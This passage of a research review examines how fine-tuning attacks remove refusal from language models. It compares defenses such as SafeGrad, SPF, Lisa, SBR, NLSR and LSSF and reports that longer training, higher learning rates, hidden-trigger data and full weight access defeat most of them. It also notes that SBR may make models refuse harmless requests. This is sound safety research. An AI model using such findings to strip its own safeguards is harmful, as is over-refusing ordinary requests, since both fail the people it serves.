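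SafeGrad and SPARD also train the model to refuse while they protect it, and much of their success seems to come from this training. Yi and colleagues ran SafeGrad with two safety losses, the KL divergence and the ordinary loss on refusal texts. With the same projection formula and ten safety examples, the harmful-response rate was 4.6% for the KL divergence and 31.5% for the ordinary loss. They varied $\rho$, the weight on the added safety gradient, from 0.5 to 100 but don't report a run with $\rho = 0$, which would have tested the projection alone. Their comparison with mixed-in safety data doesn't isolate the projection's effect either, because SafeGrad uses a batch of safety examples at every step, which gives them much more weight than mixing 100 of them into 1,000 training examples.

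SPARD's results depend heavily on which refusals it uses. In one test, the ASR was 68.8% when the safe examples had little in common with the training data and 11.4% when they were fairly similar to it. The training data in this test included the attacker's harmful examples, so the most similar safe examples tend to be refusals of similar requests. With examples chosen for both similarity and variety, SPARD left both models in the table safer than they were before training, which it could not have done just by protecting the safety they already had.

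SPF never adds the safety gradient, yet it also made models safer than they were before fine-tuning. After training on mathematics, Mistral's ASR fell from 23.6% to 1.8%. After training on database queries, Llama-3.1-8B's ASR under one strong jailbreak method fell from 73.5% to 17.6%. Zhang and colleagues explain that SPF leaves a step unchanged when it favors refusal and corrects it when it doesn't. The steps that favor refusal therefore accumulate. This could also make a model refuse too much, but Zhang and colleagues don't report how often their models refuse harmless requests.

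SPF could still provide evidence about location with two further measurements. The first is the overlap between the ten directions at the start of training and the ten at the end, and the second is the ASR of a version that keeps the starting directions throughout. If the overlap were high and the fixed version worked as well as the recomputed one, the claim that refusal depends on a stable set of directions would be much stronger.

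### Do low-rank gradients contradict the negative result on subspaces?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a stable low-rank subspace governs safety, while Ponkshe and colleagues found no linear subspace that separates safety from other learning. Their measurements are compatible because a subspace can be low-rank without being specific to safety. For example, ten directions can contain most of the safety gradient even if the model also uses them for mathematics.

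SPF's results show that the safety and task gradients share some directions. Zhang and colleagues report negative cosines between the two gradients for mathematics and database queries. If the gradients occupied orthogonal subspaces, their dot product would be zero and SPF's projection would remove nothing. Ponkshe and colleagues' results would lead us to expect this overlap.

Another difference is that Ponkshe and colleagues projected finished updates onto fixed directions taken from weight differences, whereas SPF takes its directions from the gradient at the current weights and applies them during training. Because SPF acts during training, the model can learn the task in other ways, as SaLoRA's models did, which probably explains why SPF hardly affected mathematics accuracy. The size of the subspace may matter too. Ten directions are about 0.24% of the 4,096 output directions of a typical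 matrix in these models, and Ponkshe and colleagues tested no share smaller than 1%. SPF began to reduce accuracy at $k = 100$, or about 2.4%.

The remaining disagreement is over what "stable" means. Zhang and colleagues show that, at a given moment in training, the strongest directions are nearly the same for one example as for a batch. They do not show that the directions stay the same as training proceeds, and a defense that recomputes them at every step does not need them to.

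## How longer or adaptive fine-tuning defeats the constraints

SafeGrad, SPF and SPARD keep correcting the model during training because a constraint computed once can go out of date as the weights move. More epochs and a higher learning rate move the weights further, but most of the defenses have been tested only in short runs at settings their developers chose. These tests are weak evidence about how long refusal would last under harder training.

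### Four grades of attack

The tests differ in how much freedom they give the attacker:

- **Default training:** the run uses ordinary settings, on harmless data or with harmful examples mixed in.
- **More training:** the data stays the same, but the run has more epochs or a higher learning rate.
- **Chosen data:** the attacker knows which defense the provider uses and picks training examples to get around it.
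- **Full access:** the attacker has the weights, runs the training and can drop any constraint.

The table sorts the defenses described so far by the hardest test each faced in the experiments above.

| Hardest test | Defenses |
|---|---|
| Default training, harmless data only | Li and Kim's neuron freeze, WSR-Tune, SaLoRA |
| Default training with harmful examples | Freezing single weights (probably), SPPFT, ProCon, RefusalGuard, SafeLoRA, AsFT, SPARD |
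| More training | CWAC, SafeGrad, SPF |
| Chosen data | None |
| Full access | None, because these constraints exist only while the provider runs the training |

Freezing single weights is a "probably" because Wei and colleagues called their data Alpaca, but the damage looked like the effect of harmful examples.

CWAC did badly in the only test that changed the learning rate alone. SafeGrad's higher learning rate came with a different model and different data. SPF withstood longer training, according to its developers.

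A test with chosen fine-tuning data would be the best evidence about the no-bypass claim, but nobody seems to have run one against a defense that anchors a located component. Guo and colleagues came closest by selecting harmless examples by gradient conflict, but they did not use a defense.

### Higher learning rates and more epochs

*Antidote* (Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2024) tested four existing defenses at different training settings and found that a large learning rate or many epochs could defeat all of them. The paper notes that customers need such settings to learn some tasks well. Two of the defenses, Vaccine and RepNoise, are applied before the model is fine-tuned on the customer's data. Vaccine trains the model to refuse while disturbing its activations, and RepNoise pushes its activations on harmful text toward random noise. The other two act during fine-tuning. Lisa alternates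 between safety examples and the customer's data and penalizes the distance the weights move, while LDIFS penalizes changes in the activations. Huang had helped develop Vaccine and Lisa, so he had little reason to make them look bad, although the paper also proposes a new defense.

The table shows results for a Llama-2-7B model that the group had aligned, after fine-tuning on data that was 20% harmful and 80% school mathematics. Each cell gives the harmful-response rate, then accuracy on mathematics, both in percent.

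| Epochs | No defense | Lisa | LDIFS | Antidote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.5 / 21.0 | 55.4 / 4.5 | 56.7 / 4.9 | 61.5 / 13.6 |
| 5 | 78.9 / 25.8 | 54.8 / 4.5 | 61.5 / 5.0 | 66.8 / 17.8 |
| 10 | 79.9 / 26.5 | 71.5 / 21.7 | 64.9 / 5.7 | 66.6 / 19.8 |
| 40 | 78.7 / 24.6 | 75.0 / 24.4 | 72.4 / 6.1 | 63.6 / 13.9 |

Lisa seemed to help for the first five epochs, but the model learned almost no mathematics in that time. Between epochs 5 and 10 it learned the mathematics and the harmful behavior together. Raising the learning rate had the same effect. When the rate went from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-3}$, the harmful-response rate of the model trained with Lisa rose from 55.0% to 77.3%, and its accuracy rose from 5.7% to 24.7%. LDIFS did worse, because it kept the model from learning mathematics at every training length while the harmful-response rate kept rising. Vaccine and RepNoise made no useful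 difference at any number of epochs.

These models were weakly aligned from the start. At the lowest learning rate, the undefended model learned almost no mathematics and still gave harmful responses to 52.8% of the test prompts. The defenses therefore had only about 27 points of safety to protect, and the experiment is weak evidence about models that refuse nearly everything before fine-tuning.

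Antidote, the group's own defense, acts after training. It scores each weight by its size times the strength of the activations it receives from harmful examples, then deletes the highest-scoring weights (5% of them for mathematics, 20% for other tasks). The harmful-response rate barely changed with the number of epochs, but it stayed above 60%. After 40 epochs of training, the deletion lowered accuracy by more than 10 points.

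In one of the group's control experiments, scoring the weights on harmless data instead of harmful data raised the average harmful-response rate by only 1.1 points, from 67.4% to 68.5%. If the harmful behavior sat in particular weights that the harmful examples pick out, the choice of data should have mattered more. In *Panacea*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found something similar without scoring the weights. Adding random noise to a fine-tuned model's weights lowered its harmful-response rate. Stronger noise lowered it further, but accuracy on the new task also fell, to 0.7% at the strongest setting. Damaging a fine-tuned model almost anywhere seems to weaken what it learned most recently, including the harmful behavior.

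Zhang and colleagues later repeated the test of longer training on models with much stronger refusal. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which started with an attack success rate (ASR) of 1.5%, on their hundred harmful examples with four defenses that also train on safety examples. SafeTune mixes the safety examples into the customer's data. BackdoorAlign adds a secret phrase to the safety examples, which the provider later attaches to users' prompts to trigger refusals. DeepAlign concentrates on the first few tokens of the answer. The table gives the ASR in percent.

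| Defense | 5 epochs | 10 epochs | 20 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.5 | 97.6 | 100.0 |
| SafeTune | 25.4 | 36.3 | 64.7 |
| Lisa | 12.0 | 26.5 | 55.8 |
| BackdoorAlign | 10.0 | 15.4 | 46.3 |
| DeepAlign | 4.6 | 10.8 | 26.4 |

Every defense weakened at every step, including with Mistral and Qwen models and with harmless data. DeepAlign looks excellent after five epochs and mediocre after twenty, so testing for only five would have led to a different conclusion. The numbers come from the group that developed SPF, a competing defense, but they agree with Huang and colleagues' findings on a different model.

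### When the attacker has the weights

Developers can build protection into a model with public weights only before release, and an attacker can then train the model for as long as it takes to defeat that protection. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, surveyed fifteen defenses of this kind and attacked six of them on four open models. They trained each defended model on 9,000 harmful examples for three epochs (3,375 steps) at each of three learning rates, for 72 runs in total. They measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT and general ability with 600 test questions at 21 points during each run.

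Harmfulness was higher at the end of fine-tuning than at release in all 72 runs, by 0.372 on average and by at least 0.022. Some rise is expected after thousands of steps on only harmful examples, so the comparison with undefended models is more informative. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the defenses made practically no difference. The six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one finished at 0.528.

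One combination, VAA on Zephyr-7B, held up, with a StrongREJECT score that never exceeded 0.069. VAA trains the model to keep refusing under small changes to its weights, but it had already cut the model's general ability from 0.664 to 0.425 before the attack began. Because StrongREJECT gives higher scores to more useful answers, the low score could mean that the model kept refusing or that it had become too weak to give useful answers. On Qwen3-8B with VAA, harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and ended at 0.241, while general ability fell to 0.255, which is close to guessing.

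Zloczower and colleagues ran each attack with a single random seed and used one dataset. They deliberately changed only the learning rate and the length of training, which is a mild attack for someone with full access to the model. None of the six defenses they tested protects a located component. The closest in their survey is LoX, which strengthens the main directions of the weight change $V$ between the pretrained and the aligned model, but they didn't test it.

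They also recount an earlier evaluation in which Xiangyu Qi (the first author of the 2023 study of fine-tuning attacks) and others tested RepNoise and TAR, a defense that trains the model against simulated attacks. Changing the random seed, the training software, the learning-rate schedule or the data was enough to overturn the original conclusions. Such differences arise by accident between two people's setups, so an attacker would introduce them without trying.

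Hossain and colleagues found that two defenses tuned against a weakened fine-tuning attack failed against a stronger one. The weakened attack used at most 64 training steps and data that was only 2% harmful. With the tuned version of Booster, which penalizes how much a simulated harmful step would help the attacker, Qwen3-8B's StrongREJECT score after this attack fell from 0.56 to 0.07. They then searched for the best attack settings against each finished defense. Under the full-strength attack, the score was at least 0.82 for every version of both defenses, including the tuned Booster.

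In a wider comparison, they applied seven such defenses to Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B models, using the original papers' default settings. Four of the seven left the average score under malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended models' score, and two others badly damaged the Llama models' general ability without stopping the attacks. TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. They also cite a review by Casper and others, who noted that papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while the best defense tested by outsiders lasted several hundred.

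Safeguards that don't rely on refusal may last longer. *Deep Ignorance* reports that models pretrained on data with dangerous material filtered out seem to resist more fine-tuning than earlier studies had tried. A model that never learned a fact can't reveal it when it stops refusing, so this result isn't evidence about where refusal is stored.

### Holding distance or drift constant

In *Safety Anchor*, Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) investigated why constraints fail under long training. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on 500 harmful examples for 600 steps while penalizing some measure of change, and checked whether the model could still become harmful.

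The first measure, the distance between the current weights and the original ones, stayed almost constant, at 0.90 after 60 steps and 0.88 after 600, but the harmful-response rate rose from 8% to 73%. A model trained on harmless film reviews without any penalty moved more than twice as far. In the next experiment, which penalized the change in activations across all layers, the average drift stayed near 35 between steps 120 and 480, but the harmful-response rate rose from 12% to 59%.

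Longer fine-tuning can remove refusal without moving the model farther from its starting weights. Suppose a model has two weights, both starting at 0, and refusal depends only on the first. After 60 steps the weights are at (0, 0.9) and refusal is intact. After 600 steps they are at (−0.9, 0) and refusal is gone. Both points are 0.9 from the start, but in different directions. Similarly, a fixed amount of activation drift can be at right angles to the refusal direction early in training and along it later.

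In this example refusal is stored entirely in the first weight. The two stress tests are therefore good evidence that limiting the total size of a change doesn't protect refusal, but they aren't evidence against the localization claim. They weaken the case for SafeLoRA and AsFT if those defenses work mostly by limiting how much the weights change, but not the case for the ProCon penalty, which doesn't limit total drift.

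The penalty on weight distance was weak, although Lu and colleagues describe the constraints as strict. Its coefficient was 0.01, so a distance of 0.9 added less than 0.01 to the loss. They also compare a harmful run with the penalty to a harmless run without it, so both the data and the penalty differ. A harmful run without the penalty would show whether the penalty limited how far the weights moved or whether this training doesn't move them far anyway.

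### Are harmful directions everywhere?

Their third stress test limited the directions in which the model could change. They used LoRA at rank 1, so that the update to each weight matrix is

$$\Delta W = BA^{\top},$$

where $A$ and $B$ are single lists of numbers. They filled $A$ with random values and froze it, so training could change only $B$. They ran this eight times with different random values, and the harmful-response rate exceeded 65% every time. The eight updates were also nearly at right angles to each other, with cosines below 0.01. Lu and colleagues conclude that harmful directions are "ubiquitous" in the weights, and that a defense can't block them all.

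All eight runs succeeded, which shows that fine-tuning needs very little freedom to undo refusal. But the conclusion about directions doesn't follow, because only half of the update is random. For incoming activations $h$, the update adds $B\,(A\cdot h)$ to the layer's output. The random half, $A$, determines how strongly the update responds to a prompt, and $B$ determines what it adds to the output. Training could choose $B$ freely, so it could push the output against the refusal direction in all eight runs.

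Suppose harmful prompts produce $h = (2, 4)$, and the first of the layer's two outputs is a refusal signal with a value of 4. One run has $A = (1, 0)$ and learns $B = (-2, 0)$, which adds $-2 \times 2 = -4$ to the signal. Another has $A = (0, 1)$ and learns $B = (-1, 0)$, which adds $-1 \times 4 = -4$. As matrices, the two updates are

$$\begin{pmatrix}-2 & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix}0 & -1\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

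They are exactly at right angles, and both erase the same refusal signal.

The small cosines are not evidence of separate routes either. The cosine between two such updates is the cosine between the two $A$s times the cosine between the two $B$s. Two random lists of 4,096 numbers typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{4096} \approx 0.016$, so the updates would be nearly at right angles even if every run had learned the same $B$. Lu and colleagues' proof of this holds for any $B$.

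A random $A$ can probably work because different prompts share strong patterns in their activations, as Ponkshe and colleagues found. $A\cdot h$ would then be similar for most prompts, so the update would add roughly the same vector to the output each time. With a suitable $B$, this would resemble the experiment in which Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction, so an update with a random $A$ can still act through the located component.

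Lu and colleagues also prove that a random $A$ almost always leaves some change in $B$ that lowers the harmful loss. This would be equally true of a model that stored refusal in one place. They extend the argument to defended models, arguing that a defense blocks few of the thousands of directions available. This assumes that some of the harmful gradient survives the defense. Each token contributes to the gradient only along its own incoming activations, so a defense that blocked every direction in those activations would leave nothing for a random $A$ to use. CWAC's weight constraint is a partial attempt to do this.

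No defense was active during the random-direction runs. A more informative experiment would repeat the eight runs while preventing $B$ from writing along the refusal direction. If the model still became harmful, that would be good evidence of a bypass route. Comparing the learned $B$s with the refusal direction would be an even easier check.

### Anchoring the output

Lu and colleagues draw a practical lesson from their stress tests, which is to constrain the very end of the network. A language model picks each token by comparing its final hidden state $h$, the activations after the last layer, with a fixed list of numbers $w_t$ for every token $t$ in its vocabulary:

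$$\text{score}(t) = h\cdot w_t.$$

Whatever happens in earlier layers, the model can't begin a harmful answer unless $h$ changes to favor a different first token. Their defense, Safety Bottleneck Regularization (SBR), keeps $h$ in place for a few harmful prompts, the anchors. Before training, it records the final hidden state $h_0$ of the original model at the end of each of $K$ anchors $x'$. During training, it adds the squared difference to the loss:

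$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{x'}\lVert h(x') - h_0(x')\rVert^2.$$

The defense uses eight anchors and $\lambda = 50$ by default. The anchors have no answers attached, so the defense doesn't train the model on refusals.

Lu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on four tasks with 10% harmful examples. The average harmful-response rate was 70.70% after ordinary training and 5.68% with SBR, which caused no loss of task performance. DeepAlign, the best of the other defenses, had a rate of 25.10%, while Lisa, Vaccine and Booster all exceeded 50%. Using a single randomly chosen anchor cut the rate from 67.8% to about 6%.

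They suggest that one anchor is enough because harmful prompts end up close together in the final hidden state. The average squared distance from a bomb-making question to 100 other harmful prompts was about 2.5, compared with 6.8 for 100 harmless ones. But the harmless prompts were film reviews, which differ from harmful questions in almost every way. Ordinary questions that merely sound dangerous might lie much closer to the anchor, and a model trained with SBR could start refusing them, which the four tasks wouldn't reveal.

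In tests beyond default training, SBR held for 50 epochs, while the rates for rival defenses exceeded 30% within 10. With 30% harmful examples, SBR's rate was 7.3% for Llama and 10.3% for a Gemma model. SBR also held against data with a hidden trigger, which teaches the model to refuse as usual unless a particular phrase appears in the prompt. When the phrase was present, the rate was 65.68% with ordinary training and 4.70% with SBR. Such data is harder to detect, but it is designed to hide the damage rather than to get around SBR in particular.

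Every run used a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, a tenth of the rate at which CWAC lost most of its refusals. Lu and colleagues don't report an attack by someone who knows about the anchors, and no independent test of SBR seems to have appeared yet. Given how the other defenses fared when outsiders tested them, SBR's low reported rates deserve some caution. The penalty fixes only the state from which the model picks its first token, which leaves open whether refusal would survive training that makes the rest of the answer harmful. Like the other penalties, SBR offers no protection against an attacker with full access.

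As with the gradient projections, success with SBR is not evidence of where refusal is stored, because after training a model could compute its refusals in entirely different layers without incurring a penalty.

One experiment does concern location. Lu and colleagues applied the SBR penalty to the activations at one earlier layer at a time, using the even-numbered layers from 2 to 30. The harmful-response rate was 76.8% with layer 2 anchored and fell gradually to 55.9% with layer 30 anchored. With the last layer anchored, it was 5.8%. They argue that the layers after the anchor can rebuild the harmful answer, and that having fewer of them leaves less room for this. If so, the two layers after layer 30 were enough to override a state that would normally have led to refusal.

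A simpler possibility is that the penalty held some layers much more loosely than others, because it used the same form and the same $\lambda$ at every layer even though activations differ in size. It also covered only a few prompts, and activations at layer 30 may have changed for the rest. Lu and colleagues don't report how far the activations at the anchored layer moved on the test prompts. That measurement would show whether the later layers had bypassed an intact refusal signal or the signal had disappeared before it reached them.

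## Whether fine-tuning damages the located part or goes around it

Lu and colleagues' result for layer 30, like the loss of refusal in any fine-tuned model, has two possible explanations. Training may damage the located component until it no longer produces refusals. Or training may bypass the component, which still works, by changing other parts of the model so that they override its output or no longer give it the inputs it needs. Anchoring a component can prevent damage to it but not a bypass.

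### Where the bypass idea comes from

Freezing the safety-ranked weights failed to protect Llama 2 during fine-tuning, so Wei and colleagues suggested that fine-tuning goes around them. They credit the idea to Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), whose paper *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* is about toxic language in GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019 that was not trained to refuse.

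In this model's feed-forward blocks, each neuron has incoming weights, which determine when it activates, and outgoing weights, which determine what it adds to the residual stream. Lee, Bai and colleagues found neurons whose outgoing weights promote toxic words. They then trained the model on pairs of nontoxic and toxic continuations with direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of preferred texts relative to rejected ones. On 1,199 prompts that tend to elicit toxic text, the toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. The weights hardly changed anywhere in the model, including in the toxic neurons, and all kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with their original versions. Many tiny changes in earlier layers together shifted the residual stream so that it activated the toxic neurons less.

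To undo the DPO training, they multiplied the incoming weights of seven toxic neurons by ten. Toxicity rose to 0.458, while the model's perplexity on ordinary text stayed about the same. The shift produced by DPO remained but was no longer large enough to keep the toxic neurons inactive. This bypassed the safety training, but the researchers made the change by hand, and it concerned toxic continuations, not refusals. Wei and colleagues applied the idea to harmful fine-tuning without testing it directly. Their freezing experiment doesn't show what training does to the highest-ranked weights when those weights are free to change.

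An earlier study suggests damage. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) found that fine-tuning rarely alters what a model can already do. It usually adds a small change on top, which they call a wrapper, and further fine-tuning on a related task can restore the hidden ability within a few gradient steps. They warn that people could accidentally remove a model's safety wrapper this way. If refusal is a wrapper, losing it means training has damaged the wrapper. Lee, Bai and colleagues point out that these wrappers were in the late layers, while the change they found with DPO was spread over the whole model. They guess that DPO spreads its changes because it penalizes departures from the original model's probabilities.

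*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) examines safety training more closely, using small models trained on artificial data and the Llama 2 and Llama 3 models. The change in the feed-forward weights, $\Delta W$, writes mostly to output directions that the old weights hardly used. It responds much more strongly to unsafe inputs than to safe ones, so the two kinds of input form separate clusters. For the Llama models, $\Delta W$ is the same kind of difference as $V$, so it includes the effects of more than safety training.

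Jain, Lubana and colleagues also found that successful jailbreaks produce activations similar to those of safe inputs, so $\Delta W$ has little effect on them. In the artificial setting, the most effective kind of jailbreak worked 97.2% of the time. These jailbreaks bypass the safety mechanism without any change to the weights, because the prompt doesn't trigger it. Fine-tuning could also stop plain harmful requests from triggering the mechanism by changing the earlier layers, but they didn't test this.

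### Putting the original component back

Researchers can distinguish the two explanations directly by fine-tuning the model until it complies with harmful requests, then restoring the located component to its original state. If refusal returns, fine-tuning damaged the component, and if the model still complies, fine-tuning went around it.

The earlier constructed example shows why the restored part must have its original strength. In it, the model refuses when the refusal margin $m = a + b$ is above 0, and $a$, the located part, starts at 3.

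| What training did | $a$ | $b$ | Margin | Margin with original $a = 3$ | Margin with amplified $a = 6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage | −1 | 0 | −1 | 3 | 6 |
| Bypass | 3 | −4 | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| Some of each | 1 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 4 |

In the bypass row, using the original value changes nothing, but an amplified value makes the model refuse again even though $a$ was never damaged. A repair that uses a strengthened component can therefore succeed whether fine-tuning damaged the component or bypassed it. The last row shows that even a successful repair at the original strength doesn't rule out a partial bypass.

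Researchers can restore a component's weights or its activations, and the results can differ. If fine-tuning left the weights intact but changed the inputs they receive from earlier layers, restoring the weights does nothing, while activation patching restores refusal. Activation patching replaces the component's output with the output it gave in the original model for the same prompt. If later layers override the component, neither method works.

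### Replacing neurons from an amplified model

Neuron-level safety realignment (NLSR), which Yi, Zheng and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2025, repairs a model after fine-tuning without further training. The method starts by constructing a reference model that is safer than the original. The researchers aligned Llama-3-8B themselves with 2,000 examples, once with ordinary training on safe answers, which gave the LoRA weights $W_0$, and once with preference training such as DPO, which gave $W_a$. The reference weights are

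$$W_e = (1+\beta)W_a - \beta W_0,$$

with $\beta = 0.9$. This continues along the line from the less safe model to the safer one. Jain, Lubana and colleagues had done much the same with $\Delta W$ and found that going beyond the trained weights made a weakly aligned model more resistant to jailbreaks.

NLSR then selects about 20% of the neurons as safety-critical, using the output patterns that matter most for safe answers in the reference model. After the customer's fine-tuning, it compares these neurons with the reference layer by layer. In some layers, mostly those with the largest differences, it overwrites the safety-critical neurons with their reference values. It leaves all other neurons as fine-tuned.

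Yi, Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned the DPO-aligned model on 1,000 film reviews, with 5% of them replaced by harmful examples. They also ran a control that most of the anchoring studies lack, in which they replaced randomly chosen neurons. The table gives their results in percent.

| Neurons replaced | Harmful responses | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6 | 94.8 |
| Random selection | 46.1 | 95.8 |
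| Highest SNIP scores | 30.1 | 96.0 |
| NLSR's selection | 20.4 | 96.2 |

Replacing the selected neurons lowered the rate by 36 points, compared with about 10 for random neurons, so the location of the replaced neurons clearly matters for the repair. The researchers attribute the smaller drop to safety-critical neurons that the random selection included by chance. This is plausible, because a random fifth of the network should contain about a fifth of the selected neurons, and a fifth of 36 points is about 7.

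But the replacement values came from the amplified model, so the experiment can't show whether fine-tuning damaged the located part or went around it. A second experiment left out the amplification, so the replacement values presumably came from the original aligned model. This is much closer to a real restoration test. The table gives harmful-response rates in percent after training on two other tasks.

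| Task | No repair | Repair without amplification | Repair with amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 55.7 | 44.4 | 29.9 |
| School mathematics | 53.2 | 41.5 | 25.1 |

Without amplification, the repair achieved only a little over 40% of the reduction. The exact share is uncertain because the paper's main results give lower rates for the amplified repair on the same two tasks (19.7% and 15.4%), and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

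The results for different alignment methods fit this pattern. NLSR lowered the harmful-response rate by 30 to 38 points for models aligned with preference training, but only from 53.3% to 46.6% for a model aligned with ordinary training on safe answers. Yi, Zheng and colleagues attribute the smaller drop to that model's weaker safety. If they used the same formula for that model, $W_a$ and $W_0$ would be identical and the formula would return $W_0$ without any amplification.

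The harm that remains after an unamplified repair could come from a bypass, but there are two other possible explanations. NLSR skips each layer with a probability of at least one half, so it may have left much of the damage in place. The original model may also have been only moderately safe, since it rejected nearly all harmful instructions only after amplification. An unamplified repair of every layer, with a random control, would be much more informative.

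### Subtracting the effect of harmful training

Low-rank safety subspace fusion (LSSF), by Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026), is another repair that needs no retraining on the customer's task. It works in three steps:

1. Fine-tune the original safe model on 500 harmful examples and reverse the resulting weight change. The reversed change $\delta$ is the safety vector.
2. Run 128 harmful prompts with refusals through the safe model, and find the strongest output patterns of each weight matrix, the columns of $U$.
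3. Add to the customer's fine-tuned model only the part of $\delta$ that writes along these patterns.

The LSSF tests used models trained to sort 50,000 news articles by topic, apparently with harmful examples mixed in. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests refused, as judged by Llama Guard.

| Model | Test requests | After fine-tuning | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | AdvBench | 9 | 100 |
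| | HarmfulQA | 50 | 98 |
| | CATQA | 19 | 93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | AdvBench | 4 | 100 |
| | HarmfulQA | 49 | 100 |
| | CATQA | 12 | 100 |

The repair restored refusal almost completely and changed classification accuracy by only one point in either model. It also worked after full fine-tuning on medical questions, and the repaired Llama model then refused 99% of the requests in each test.

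However, LSSF doesn't put any original weights back. The safety vector reverses everything that one harmful training run did, including any bypass. In the constructed example, if harmful training leaves $a$ at 3 and lowers $b$ by 4, the reversed change raises $b$ by 4 and restores refusal, although the located part was never damaged. LSSF's success does show that the effects of harmful training are similar enough between runs that reversing one run's effects can cancel another's.

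LSSF can also strengthen the component. Each pattern in $U$ gets a weight $\alpha_i$, highest for the strongest pattern and falling to 1 for the weakest one kept, and the repair uses the matrix

$$P = U\,\mathrm{diag}(\alpha_1^2, \alpha_2^2, \ldots)\,U^{\top}.$$

Zhou, Qiu and colleagues used $\alpha_1 = 1.5$ when they compared models of different sizes. Because the weights are squared, this multiplies the strongest part of the repair by 2.25. When they kept fewer patterns, the model was less safe at $\alpha_1 = 1$, but raising $\alpha_1$ above 2.5 made it nearly as safe as the original. Amplifying a few patterns to more than six times their normal strength could therefore make up for the missing ones. Amplification isn't always necessary, since refusal approached 100% at $\alpha_1 = 1$ when they kept enough patterns.

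The repaired models may even be safer than the originals. In another of the paper's experiments, the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 87% of AdvBench requests and the repaired model refused 100%, which suggests that the repair did more than undo damage.

Zhou, Qiu and colleagues don't report a test that adds $\delta$ along random output patterns. The closest is their comparison with RESTA, which adds a safety vector without the projection. On the news task, RESTA lowered the Llama model's accuracy from 86% to 69% and restored refusal on only 51% of AdvBench requests. The projection therefore seems to help, but it isn't the only difference between the methods, because RESTA also discards some of the vector's entries and rescales the rest.

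### Inside models that have stopped refusing

Other studies examine a fine-tuned model's activations without repairing it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) distinguishes the internal signal that a request is harmful from the signal that leads the model to refuse. When the researchers fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests, the harmfulness signal stayed mostly unchanged, even with more training examples. The models could apparently still detect harmful requests but no longer refused them. The harmfulness signal also varies by type of risk, while the refusal signal is similar across types, so the two are probably separate parts of the mechanism.

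Guo and colleagues found that part of the refusal signal can survive harmless fine-tuning. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final scoring step to the activations of earlier layers to see which next tokens would score highest. In the fine-tuned model, the score for words that begin a refusal still rose through the middle and late layers, but the score for words that begin a compliant answer rose earlier and ended higher. They conclude that harmless fine-tuning mostly leaves safety-related signals intact and changes the late computation that determines whether these signals lead to refusal.

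Activation patching seems to support this, but the test is weak. Replacing the fine-tuned model's final-layer activations with the safe model's restored 96.9% of the original difference between the refusal and compliance scores. Only the scoring step follows the final layer, so if the patch covers the whole final state, the safe model's scores must return almost regardless of what fine-tuning changed. Patches at earlier layers are more informative because the fine-tuned layers after them can still override the restored signal.

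Harmful fine-tuning had similar effects in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), which presents a defense for models that write code. Across five models, the probability of beginning an answer with a refusal fell from 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07. The later layers of the original model favored words such as "sorry", and after harmful training they favored affirmative words and code. Some refusal signal may remain, because a list of the most favored words leaves out weaker signals ranked below them. The signal did weaken in Asif and Amiri's unpenalized model, so training may both weaken and override it.

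Another test is whether adding the original refusal direction to a fine-tuned model makes it refuse again. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes this as a repair. It writes the original model's direction into the fine-tuned model's weights, reversing the edit Arditi and colleagues used to remove refusal. If this works, the later layers must still respond to the direction. But a strong enough push along the direction could also overcome a bypass, as with the amplified $a$ in the table.

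*Behind Harmful Compliance* (2026) describes a more precise version that avoids this problem. For each prompt, it measures how much of the refusal direction $v$ is present in the original model ($c_0$) and in the unsafe one ($c$), and changes the unsafe model's activations $h$ to

$$h' = h + \lambda\,(c_0 - c)\,v.$$

At $\lambda = 1$, the patch gives the unsafe model the same amount of $v$ as the original model and leaves everything at right angles to $v$ unchanged. For example, if the original model has $c_0 = 3$ and the unsafe model has $c = 1$, the patch adds two units of $v$. If $c$ were already 3, the patch would do nothing, and a model that complied anyway would have bypassed the direction. The method also applies patches of the same size along random directions to test whether any disturbance of that size would bring refusals back.

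### Can both explanations be true?

Fine-tuning might remove refusal by damaging the located part when training is unconstrained, and by going around it when a defense prevents that damage. In the version of the constructed example where $b$ trains slowly, each step lowers $a$ by 0.5 and $b$ by 0.1. After seven unconstrained steps, $a = -0.5$ and $b = -0.7$, so the margin is −1.2 and the model complies. Restoring $a$ to 3 raises the margin to 2.3, which looks like damage. If $a$ is frozen instead, changes in $b$ alone lower the margin to −1 after 40 steps, which looks like a bypass, even though the model and training data are the same.

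The evidence for the second half of this account is good. In Li and Kim's experiment, Llama 3 lost much of its refusal after training on harmless data, even though they had frozen every unit they linked to safety. The evidence for the first half is weaker. NLSR's random control shows that the selected neurons matter more than others for a repair, but most of the repair's success depended on amplification. The drift of the refusal direction in unconstrained models is only indirect evidence of damage. The title of Lee, Lee and colleagues' paper, *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, expresses a similar idea, and their method of patching activations between a model's original and fine-tuned versions is well suited to testing it.

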